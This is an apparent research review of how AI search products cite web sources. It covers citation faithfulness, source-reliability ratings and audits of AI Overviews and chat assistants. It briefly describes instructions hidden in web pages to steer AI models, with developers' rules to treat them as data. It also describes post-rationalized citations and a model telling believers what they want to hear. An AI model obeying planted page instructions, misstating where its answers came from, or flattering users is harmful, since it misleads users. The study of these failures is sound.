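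Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations, which may all be partly right. The sources may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, the model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the sources, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. They point out that their data cannot show which of these explanations apply. Doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

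The way accuracy was scored may also hide a connection between citation support and accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for 11%, so an overview with three true, well-supported sentences would still lose many points for what it left out. Errors by the verifier would weaken any correlation further. The comparison with uncited overviews is also confounded by question type. Google left out citations more often on complex questions, where scores were lower than on simple ones, and on high-risk questions, where scores were higher. The audit is good evidence that the presence of citations is a poor guide to the quality of a medical overview, but much weaker evidence about whether a supported medical claim is more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

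### Citations added after the fact

A model can cite a page that supports its answer without having used the page to produce it. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have learned it in training and then picked out a page that matched. The reader sees the same answer and link in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization, and they call a citation faithful only if the page both supports the statement and influenced it.

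Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite its sources. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. The phrase alone gave no information, so a model that read its sources carefully should not have cited the altered passage for it. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had previously identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

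The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful goes too far. The experiment measured how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had tampered with, which gives little evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment does show that the model often chose citations by matching words.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from what it had learned in training. They looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it now gave the false number, and had relied on its training if it repeated the original.

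Across six openly available models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Much larger models may behave differently. The largest model tested relied on its memory in 8.5% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was more than a century off. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as they did to other claims.

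An automatic verifier did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it has already written. That explanation is convincing for ordinary use, where the page and the model's memory usually agree and checking whether the page supports the answer can't reveal which one it came from. It explains less about this experiment, because the researchers had removed the remembered numbers from the passages. An accurate verifier should have rejected those citations, but this one evidently failed to detect the difference.

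The same experiment shows how a false page can override correct knowledge. One of the models, with about 7 billion parameters, could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims. When given the altered passages, it followed them on 191 of those claims, so its answers were supported but false. The largest model did better in about a quarter of all cases, where it gave both the number from the passage and the one it had learned, with a warning that the source seemed to be wrong.

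Other researchers remove a source and see whether the answer changes. In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a question about the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, the model cited exactly the pages it should have. Removing one of the cited pages made little difference, but removing any one of seven uncited pages changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example. The method is also limited because it counts a source as having no influence if it merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, as *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) states.

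If a cited page is reliable and supports the answer, a reader who checks it has the same evidence however the model arrived at that answer. But how the model arrived at the answer can affect which page it cites. Suppose a model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1913, and its search returns the council's archive, the travel blog and the copy of the blog. If it looks for a page that agrees with 1913, it will cite the blog and pass over the archive. The reader will find a working link and a matching date, with no sign that a better source disagreed.

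### What support tells a reader

Unlike a model's memory, a web page usually has an author or a date, and a reader can ask whether its author was in a position to know. A supported claim deserves about as much trust as the page does on that kind of question. The reader also needs to check whether the passage is meant literally, since a slogan, a joke or the plot of a novel can contain words that seem to support the claim.

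An overview can contain an unsupported claim and still answer the query correctly. Webb does not report how many of Oumi's 137 incorrect overviews contained unsupported claims, but even if all of them did, 842 of the 979 overviews with an unsupported claim, or 86%, answered correctly. The reader of such an overview has to find the evidence elsewhere, but has little reason to assume that the main answer is wrong.

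Citations may make people less careful. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations, and that users might rely on these answers too much.

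## What makes a web source reliable, and who decides

If a claim deserves as much trust as the page that supports it, readers need a way to judge how reliable that page is. The order of search results isn't enough to judge by, because a page may rank highly for being relevant (it deals with what the user asked) or popular (many people visit it or link to it), as well as for being reliable. For example, a famous joke about a bridge could be relevant and popular without being evidence of when the bridge opened.

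### What a high ranking means

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents*, quotes a new statement of principles in which Google says its search engine is designed to organise information in a "helpful and relevant" way. Most of the systems in Google's ranking guide deal with relevance. Some match queries and pages by meaning, so a page can rank well without containing the user's exact words. Others favour recent pages when the query is about a new film or a recent earthquake. PageRank, which Google has used in changing forms since its launch, uses the links between pages. Links are partly a sign of reputation, but people also link to things because they are funny or outrageous.

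In the guide's entry on reliability, Google says several systems help it raise more authoritative pages, demote low-quality content and elevate quality journalism, but it does not explain how they identify authoritative pages. When the systems lack confidence in the overall quality of the results, Google shows users a warning with tips for a better search. The guide does not mention whether a model that answers from the same results also receives the warning.

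Google also has contractors, called search quality raters, who score samples of its search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts their number at about 16,000. In a common task that Google describes, a rater sees two sets of results, one from the current system and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well the pages in each match the query. Google uses the ratings to measure whether the change is an improvement.

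According to Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the raters' manual, no single rating can move a page up or down, because people could never rate every page on the web. Southern quotes Google's Danny Sullivan as saying "Nobody is deciding that any given source is 'authoritative' or 'trustworthy.'" But Google also uses the ratings as examples of helpful and unhelpful results when it improves its systems, so raters' preferences can indirectly affect how pages rank in general. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports a Google employee's remark that the manual is not a guide to ranking, but adds that the manual does show which pages Google wants to rank.

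Raters give two main scores. "Needs Met" measures how helpful a result is for the query, and "Page Quality" measures how well a page achieves its purpose, so a page of jokes can get the highest quality rating. Neither score measures truth. For informational pages, Google tells raters to consider accuracy. On topics that could affect someone's health, finances or safety, the content should also agree with well-established expert consensus. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* reports that Google has added the same points to its advice for website owners.

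Google asks its raters to have experience as ordinary web users, not expertise in the subject. They therefore rely a good deal on a source's reputation, which they research in news articles, independent reviews and recommendations from professional bodies. Google tells them to ignore traffic figures, because these are not evidence of a good or bad reputation.

A high ranking is still some evidence of reliability. On a credibility scale for news sites that runs from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.78 for the top result and 0.62 for the whole first page. Both averages exclude the many sites without a score, and they come from somewhat different sets of queries.

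### Reliability as a likelihood ratio

The evidence that a source provides depends on how much likelier it is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(source asserts the claim, if it is true) / P(source asserts the claim, if it is false)

P stands for probability. If the ratio is 1, the source is equally likely to make the claim whether it is true or false, so finding the claim there gives no evidence that it is true. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence.

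How probable the claim is after someone reads the source also depends on how probable it was before. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after reading = likelihood ratio × odds before reading

Suppose a source asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The source's assertion then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. If the claim initially had a 50% chance of being true, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82%. If it had only a 5% chance, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4.5:19, a probability of about 19%.

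The second result is low, even though the source asserts 90% of true claims, because so few claims of this kind are true. Out of 1,000 such unlikely claims, 50 are true and the source asserts 45 of them, while 950 are false and it asserts 190 of them. Only 45 of the 235 claims it asserts are true. A figure like "correct 95 times in 100" describes a source's accuracy on the claims it usually makes, so it does not apply to a surprising claim from the same source.

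The table compares this source with two others. All the figures are invented.

| Source | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | A 50% chance becomes | A 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source above | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 19% |
| A cautious reference work | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% | 61% |
| A site that repeats every rumour | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 5% |

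The cautious reference work leaves out most true claims, but a claim it includes is more likely to be true than one in the first source, because it so rarely includes false ones. A claim's absence from the reference work is only weak evidence that the claim is false. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true, its absence from the reference work would lower that chance to about 41%, while its absence from the first source would lower it to about 11%.

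Exact details can have very high ratios. Suppose an archive gives the right opening year for a bridge 95% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 50 wrong years. If the bridge did not open in 1931, the archive would give that year only about once in 1,000 cases, so the ratio is about 950. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly. Swapping the last two digits of 1931 produces 1913, for example, so "1913" has a lower ratio than most years would.

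Nobody has measured these probabilities for most websites. Measuring them would require many claims, already known to be true or false, that the site had a chance to publish, including false ones it chose not to publish. People instead estimate the ratio roughly by asking whether the source was in a position to know and whether it would have published the claim even if it were false.

### One site, different ratios

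What makes a web source reliable, and who decides, can vary by subject, by page and even by sentence. Google tells raters to research a site's reputation for the topic of the page, because a site can be a good source of funny videos but untrustworthy about money.

A manufacturer's page about its own vacuum cleaner might give the weight as 2.6 kg and claim that the machine lasts longer than its rivals. The company knows the weight and any customer with a scale can check it, so the company is much more likely to print that figure if it is right than if it is wrong. The company has a reason to claim that the machine lasts longer whether or not it does, so it may be about as likely to make that claim if it is false as if it is true. Google tells raters to be sceptical of what websites claim about themselves, particularly where there is a clear conflict of interest. Here the conflict affects the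 durability claim much more than the weight, so no single rating of the page would suit both.

For an earthquake scientist's personal blog, the author matters more than the site. The raters' manual says that an expert may publish research papers, keep a blog and post on social media, and it tells raters to research the person behind them. The blog probably has no editor, so it may contain more errors than a newspaper, but it may still be the better source on what causes earthquakes. That advantage doesn't extend to the scientist's views on vaccines. Automatic ratings can miss the author. When Xu and colleagues found no score for a web address, they removed the first part of the address and tried again, so a blog with no score of its own on a large hosting service would get the service's score, if there is one.

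Forum posts are often the only source for what happened to one person. Google (2022) added first-hand experience, such as having used a product or visited a place, to the qualities raters look for, alongside expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google (2023) then expanded the raters' guidance on forum pages. If someone writes that a water pump failed after eight weeks, the post is fairly good evidence that this pump failed but poor evidence that such pumps usually fail, because people with working pumps seldom write about them. The post may also be fake. Google warns raters that anyone can write a customer review, including the business's owner or someone the owner has hired.

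Official sites are usually the best source for official figures, but political pressure can make those figures unreliable. From 2007, Argentina's statistics institute published inflation figures far below independent estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over the quality of its data. If an office would report low inflation regardless of the true rate, its report is no evidence that inflation is low. But an office is very unlikely to report high inflation against the government's wishes unless it is true, so that report is very strong evidence. The same office may also remain the best source for the date of the next census. Google's raters are supposed to check even government and university pages for harmful content, because a page that looks official or expert can still mislead.

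### How the main rating systems work

Several organisations publish verdicts on individual sites, mostly news sites. One is Media Bias/Fact Check, a small American website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015. Its reviewers read a sample of a site's articles and look for failed fact checks. They rate the site's political leaning and factual reporting, and classify its credibility as low, medium or high.

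NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018, employs journalists who check each site against nine criteria. These include whether the site repeatedly publishes false content, whether it corrects errors and whether it reveals who owns it. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, which add up to a score out of 100.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They record the outcomes in categories that include "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source. A source's rating can differ by subject. For example, the list has classed Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but generally reliable on other news.

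In 2023, Lin and colleagues published PC1, a score that combines other people's ratings of web domains. PC1 stands for "first principal component", the weighted combination of ratings that captures as much of the variation between sites as possible. Where one set of ratings lacked a site, the researchers estimated the missing value from the other sets. PC1 covers 11,520 domains on a scale from 0 to 1. Reuters has a score of 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. These scores are relative, so 0.859 does not mean that 86% of the newspaper's claims are true.

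Lin and colleagues also compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. Raters who rank sites similarly can still disagree about which ones are good enough. For example, Wikipedia's editors decided in 2017 that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and that they should normally not cite it. NewsGuard at first gave the newspaper's website a failing mark too, but reversed it in January 2019 after discussions with the company. Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence if they share assumptions or read one another's verdicts.

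The choice of rating can change a study's conclusion. Xu and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with three alternatives to PC1. Two of them, including Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality grades, gave results in the same direction as PC1. The third, which is based on a network of connections between sites, showed no significant difference.

All these systems leave much of the web unrated. In the study by Xu and colleagues, PC1 had no score for about 40% of the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited, or for about 51% of the links on the first page of results. The unscored sites were mostly social platforms and organisations' own sites, such as nfl.com. The National Football League is presumably an excellent source for its own fixture list, so a missing score should not be treated as a low one.

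A single score can also cover very different material. PC1 gives Facebook's news section 0.833, about twice the score of Facebook as a whole. Scores go out of date too, because sites can improve or decline. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, allow for this by giving recent articles more weight. An article's weight is 1 / (y + 1), where y is the number of years between it and the site's latest article, so an article from the previous year counts half as much as a current one.

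### The charge of political bias

Conservatives in the United States have accused the raters of marking outlets down for their politics. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to four large technology companies and called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, has calculated that NewsGuard gives left-leaning outlets much higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, has called on the encyclopedia to abolish its source blacklists.

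NewsGuard replies that its criteria are not political and that it scores some conservative outlets above their liberal competitors. Wikipedia's editors have also deprecated left-wing sites, including Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. These examples show that the raters do not simply reward one side, but a smaller bias is still possible.

Right-leaning sites may get lower ratings on average because the raters are biased, or because the right-leaning sites in the sample publish more false claims. To tell which, researchers need ratings from other people. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, used ratings from groups of ordinary Americans with equal numbers from each political side, and still found that conservative social media users shared more low-quality news. This makes it less likely that bias among professional raters explains the whole difference. But ordinary people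 may judge a site by whether they have heard of it, and the result doesn't show whether a rater treated any particular outlet fairly.

Media Bias/Fact Check is more open to the charge than the others because it treats political leaning as one of the main signs of low credibility. Leaning is a different problem from falsehood, since a partisan site may check its facts carefully but publish only those that suit its side. Its claims can have a high likelihood ratio, but its silence about a scandal on its own side is almost no evidence that there wasn't one.

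### Language models as judges of credibility

A developer could use a language model to rate the sites instead. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe an earlier test by Yang and Menczer, who gave nine models the names of news sites and asked for credibility ratings. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another (0.79) than with experts' ratings (about 0.50), so a second model's rating adds less than a second expert's would. Models also tended to rate left-leaning sites higher, which Eldifrawi and colleagues attribute to a leaning in their training text.

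In the same test, larger models often declined to rate lesser-known sites because they lacked information, while smaller models were more likely to make mistakes. Declining is better than giving a wrong rating, but it leaves readers without a rating for obscure pages, where they most need one.

Eldifrawi and colleagues found the same difficulty with new sites. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, 30 of which appeared after the release of the models they tested. An existing method that relies heavily on a model's prior knowledge correctly graded the factual reporting of 85% of the sites, and most of its errors were on the 30 new ones. If the 85% covers all 300 sites, the method made about 45 errors, so it must have misjudged at least 23 of the 30.

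Their own method hides the site's name and works from its articles. A model (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters) checks each article against Google results and decides whether it is factual, mixed or misleading. A simple classifier then grades the site. These grades agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check's for 90% of the sites, and for 95% when recent articles counted for more. The method therefore reproduces that organisation's opinions, along with any bias in them. Because its evidence comes from a Google search, it also cannot independently check whether Google's results are reliable.

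When a model does recognise a source, the name may outweigh the article. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) showed models screenshots of news articles, changing only the outlet's name at the top, and asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". One model with about 7 billion parameters favoured "Yes" over "No" by odds of more than 500 to 1 when the name was The New York Times, and "No" by nearly 100 to 1 when it was the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's grades, but with so few outlets the uncertainty range runs from 0.26 to 1. It ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, the reverse of Media Bias/Fact Check's order.

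Liao and Cao then wrote a well-sourced version and a suspicious version of the same facts. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did. When the suspicious version appeared under a reputable name, the odds were still about 5 to 1 in favor of a "Yes". Neither a named author nor an impressive page layout affected the answer more than the article's quality did.

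This is less alarming than it sounds, because the model had to judge the source rather than the story, and one bad article does not make The New York Times untrustworthy. The model might have given the article more weight if the question had been whether the story was true. But work by Khan and colleagues, which Liao and Cao cite, suggests that wording is not the only problem. They found that twelve language models preferred certain sources in ways that could outweigh the content, even when instructed to ignore the source.

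### Developers' rules for reading web pages

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave. The parts about web pages mainly cover instructions hidden in the text, such as an instruction on a hotel's page for any AI model to recommend the hotel.

OpenAI describes the core of its Model Spec as a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In the 2025 versions, text from a web page has no authority by default. The model should treat an instruction on the page as information about the page, and should not follow it unless someone with authority has told it to.

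Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for search results and documents, and also covers whether Claude should believe them. For example, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should be suitably sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

A model can follow the rule about authority perfectly and still repeat a travel blog's wrong year for a bridge, because the blog contains no instruction. Anthropic's request for scepticism applies to the blog, but Claude has to work out for itself which websites are unreliable. Yang and Menczer found only moderate agreement between models and experts on this kind of judgement.

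## How reliable the cited sources are when measured

Several research groups have run thousands of queries through AI search products and checked the cited pages. Most scored whole sites, using ratings like those in the previous section, and one scored each page. Their results conflict in places, partly because they asked different kinds of questions and partly because many sites have no rating.

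### How faithfully AI Overviews report their sources

Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the cited sources and how well they supported the claims. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they took trending searches in 19 subject categories from Google Trends and ran them in a fresh browser from northern Virginia. The 55,393 queries produced 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into atomic claims, compared them with the text of the cited pages, and gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels.

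| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length of the show |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | One page gives 2023, another 2024 |
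| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

The last three labels count as unsupported and apply to 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with each other. For the other 7.0%, the retrieved text did not address the claim. About 42% of the overviews had support for every claim, and fewer than 3% lacked support for more than half of their claims. The evaluation did not test whether the claims were true.

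The 11% is probably too high in one respect, because the researchers' program did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which received 14.2% of the citations. A claim whose only support was in a video therefore counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues calculate that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3% if social pages supported every claim they might have supported. That estimate is too low, because under the study's own labels a claim still counts as unsupported if a video agrees with it but another cited page contradicts it. Assuming that social pages could support only the claims labelled "Omitted" gives a lower limit of about 6.7%.

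Live information caused a similar problem. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims passed. Google had taken temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the figures on the cited pages had changed by the time the program copied them.

Other errors may make the 11% too low. Two people checked 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. Both mistakes were among the 40 "Clear" and "Vague" labels, where the verifier had been too lenient. It may only have confused the two labels with each other, which would not affect the 11%. But if one in 20 accepted claims lacked support, that would add about 4,400 unsupported claims to the 10,816 the verifier found. The program also failed to extract about one fact in six, so the verifier never checked those facts.

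Oumi found support for only about two-thirds of the claims in AI Overviews, but it used harder questions, and its verifier checked the claims against only the linked passages instead of whole pages.

### Why better sources did not mean better support

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and claim support are largely independent. For example, pages cited in sport overviews averaged 0.748 on PC1, the combined credibility rating that runs from 0 to 1, while pages cited in technology overviews averaged 0.629. Yet about 89% of claims were supported in both categories, once the researchers excluded technology queries that depended on live data.

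A model can misread a reliable source, such as a Reuters article, or accurately repeat an unreliable one, such as a gossip site. If Google replaced every weak source with a strong one, the answers would be based on better evidence, but the model could still add details that appear on none of the pages.

Source reliability and rates of support are somewhat related. The five categories with the highest rates of support (health, politics, science, business, and hobbies) all had sources that scored slightly above the overall average of 0.732. Xu and colleagues suggest that support is higher for subjects where authoritative text is easier to find. Google may also apply stricter rules to subjects such as health.

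### Are the sources better than ordinary search results?

The same study found that AI Overviews cited sites that were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. The average PC1 score was 0.732 for the overviews' sources and 0.611 for the ordinary results. The overviews' sources scored higher in all 19 categories, though the difference was not statistically significant in three small ones.

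Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million AI and ordinary results. Using Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility classes, they found that AI search cited significantly more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the ratings, because a class such as "high credibility" groups very different sites together, while PC1 gives each site its own score. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the overviews also scored 0.106 higher on Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality grades (on a scale from 0 to 1), though these grades differ from its credibility classes.

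The choice of queries may matter more. Aral and colleagues drew theirs from nine existing collections, including questions typed into Google, Covid searches and shopping queries. Xu and colleagues used searches trending in the United States, about half of which were about sport. Trending searches bring up many social media posts. User-generated pages made up 41.4% of the links on the first page of results but only 14.2% of the overviews' citations, which Xu and colleagues say partly explains the overviews' higher scores. When they kept only sites that a second set of ratings also covered, the difference in PC1 fell to 0.008. The overviews' advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on which sites are compared.

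Google also changed the product between the two studies. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to run both sets of queries at the same time and score the results with both ratings.

Readers don't usually open every result on the first page. Someone who opens only the top ordinary result, which scored 0.78 on average, may see a better source than someone who opens a random citation from the overview.

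Citations to the 29.8% of cited domains that were missing from the first page scored higher on average than the others (0.758 compared with 0.724), and few of them led to user-generated pages. When the same query produced an overview on two different days, the two cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. The average scores describe AI Overviews as a whole and are a poor guide to the sources in any particular one.

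Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared the first page of Google and Bing results with six AI products: ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Grok 3, Perplexity (Sonar), Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. Most of the 55,936 queries were questions related to topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, and about 2,300 were controversial questions from Quora.

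The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the ordinary search engines returned 10.3. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in the AI products and 38% in both kinds of search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI products' sources were no more credible than the ordinary results, although the products showed fewer and could have been more selective. They took their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers mainly news sites, so the conclusion does not extend to the many other sites the products cited.

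All these comparisons leave out answers without citations, which can be common. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers and Gemini cited none in 38%. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews showed sources 92% of the time in general but only 50% for Covid queries. A product could improve its average source score by showing links only when it has good ones.

### Chat assistants and disputed claims

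In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) studied a harder situation, in which many web pages promote a false claim. They chose 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. One claim was that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA.

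In the second half of 2025, the researchers tested four assistants with web search switched on: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity with Sonar, and Qwen Chat with Qwen3 235B. They put each claim to each assistant in six wordings, using the assistants' public websites as an ordinary user would.

Researchers rated the cited sites mainly by their Media Bias/Fact Check grades, and classed government sites, research publications and fact-checkers as credible. They then used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether the cited pages supported the claims in each answer.

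| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing disinformation | Claims with support from any cited page | Claims with support from a credible page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

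Only 2% of GPT-5's sources counted as non-credible, but 15% of its conversations contained at least one disinformation site. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, compared with six for Perplexity, so it had more chances to include a bad one. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, such sources supported about 60% of the answer's factual claims.

The share of non-credible sources varied by subject. The highest for any assistant was 4.6%, for GPT-4o on the war in Ukraine. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on that subject, roughly three-quarters of them connected to Russian propaganda outlets. Some of these outlets may publish with AI systems in mind, which the next section discusses.

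These figures may make the assistants look more reliable than they are. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, so there was at least one good page to find, and fact-checking sites made up between 16% and 35% of the citations. A false claim that nobody has examined yet would be a harder test. The study also used only English instructions, so it doesn't show how the assistants would answer someone who asks about a local rumour in Polish or Turkish.

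#### When the user already believes the claim

Half the wordings came from an imaginary fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim, and half from an imaginary believer who already accepted it. The believer might say that certain discoveries had shown the claim to be true and ask for supporting details. The share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% for the fact-checker to 2.7% for the believer with GPT-4o, and from 1.9% to 2.2% with GPT-5. It hardly changed for Qwen Chat and fell slightly for Perplexity.

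The effect is small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap even for GPT-4o. In one of the three fact-checker wordings, the user asked the assistant to explain the claim "given that" it was true, much as a believer would, which may also have weakened the contrast. The scores for sources and support don't measure whether the assistant agreed with the user, so an assistant could cite excellent pages and still tell believers what they wanted to hear.

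#### GPT-5's thinking mode

GPT-5 can reason before it answers, which OpenAI calls thinking. In this study, the system turned thinking on automatically in 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of the sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the others.

The difference is large and appears in all five subjects, so it does not come only from GPT-5 using thinking more often in subjects with good sources. But GPT-5 selected which questions to use thinking on, and those questions may have had better pages available. Vykopal and colleagues did not run the same questions with thinking on and off, which would be needed to show that thinking caused the improvement.

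### Few bad sources, many unrated ones

The credible and non-credible shares in the table do not add up to 100% because some sources, 26.6% for GPT-5, are in neither group. These include sites with a mixed record, such as social media, and possibly unrated sites. Vykopal and colleagues write that they excluded unrated sites, but the formula in their appendix gives unrated and mixed sites the same score, zero, so it is unclear how many of the 26.6% are unrated.

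The measured share of unreliable sources depends on how an audit treats sites that have no rating. Suppose an assistant cites 100 sites, of which 58 have a good rating, 2 have a bad one and 40 have none. An auditor who counts all 100 sites will report that 2% are unreliable, while one who leaves out the unrated sites will report 2 out of 60, or 3.3%. The same ratings are also consistent with a true figure of 12%, which would be the case if a quarter of the unrated sites were unreliable.

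The rated sites are also not a random sample. A new site set up to publish false stories will probably have no rating, so a low share of sources known to be unreliable is weak evidence about the roughly 40% of AI Overviews' citations that have no PC1 score.

Missing ratings can also make good sources look bad. In the study of chat assistants, credible pages supported only 53% to 67% of the statements for local claims, compared with 81% to 87% for health claims. Vykopal and colleagues think credible information on local matters is harder to find. That may be true, but an American rating site probably also covers fewer of the newspapers that report on Malta or Burkina Faso.

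### Rating pages instead of sites

An auditor can avoid gaps in the ratings by reading the pages. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SourceBench* for 3,996 sources that 12 systems cited or returned for 100 queries. The queries came in equal numbers from five collections: shopping requests, questions that require combining facts, claims to verify, debatable issues and questions from Quora. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, the site's authority and readability. The overall score, out of 100, gives extra weight to the first three.

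| System | Overall score | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Authority of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.24 | 4.21 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| Exa (search tool) | 80.1 | 3.65 | 4.12 | 4.24 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 |
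| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.63 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 |

Google's top five ordinary results came seventh, ahead of four of the eight AI models. All the systems except GPT-5 scored within about five points of each other.

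This ranking puts GPT-5 first and Perplexity tenth, whereas in the study of chat assistants Perplexity had the highest share of credible sources and GPT-5 the lowest. The neutrality criterion explains part of Perplexity's low position, but GPT-5 is also well ahead on the authority of the sites. The studies used different questions, and Jin and colleagues tested Sonar Pro, a different version of Perplexity's model. Both rankings may be right for their own questions, so neither shows which assistant has the best sources in general.

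The "factual accuracy" score in this benchmark measures how well a page supports its claims, not whether they are true. A page gets 5 if it backs its claims with primary sources and 3 if its claims are plausible but have no evidence or links. A page with a correct date would therefore score lower without a footnote than with one. The score is a reasonable measure of how easily a reader can check a page, but it can miss an error that has an impressive reference.

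The scores also depend on a model that was tested on only 45 pages. Two graduate students graded those pages, and the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the criterion, with the largest difference for freshness. Jin and colleagues used the same pages to choose the examples in the model's instructions, so its error on new pages could be larger. One of Jin's colleagues, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

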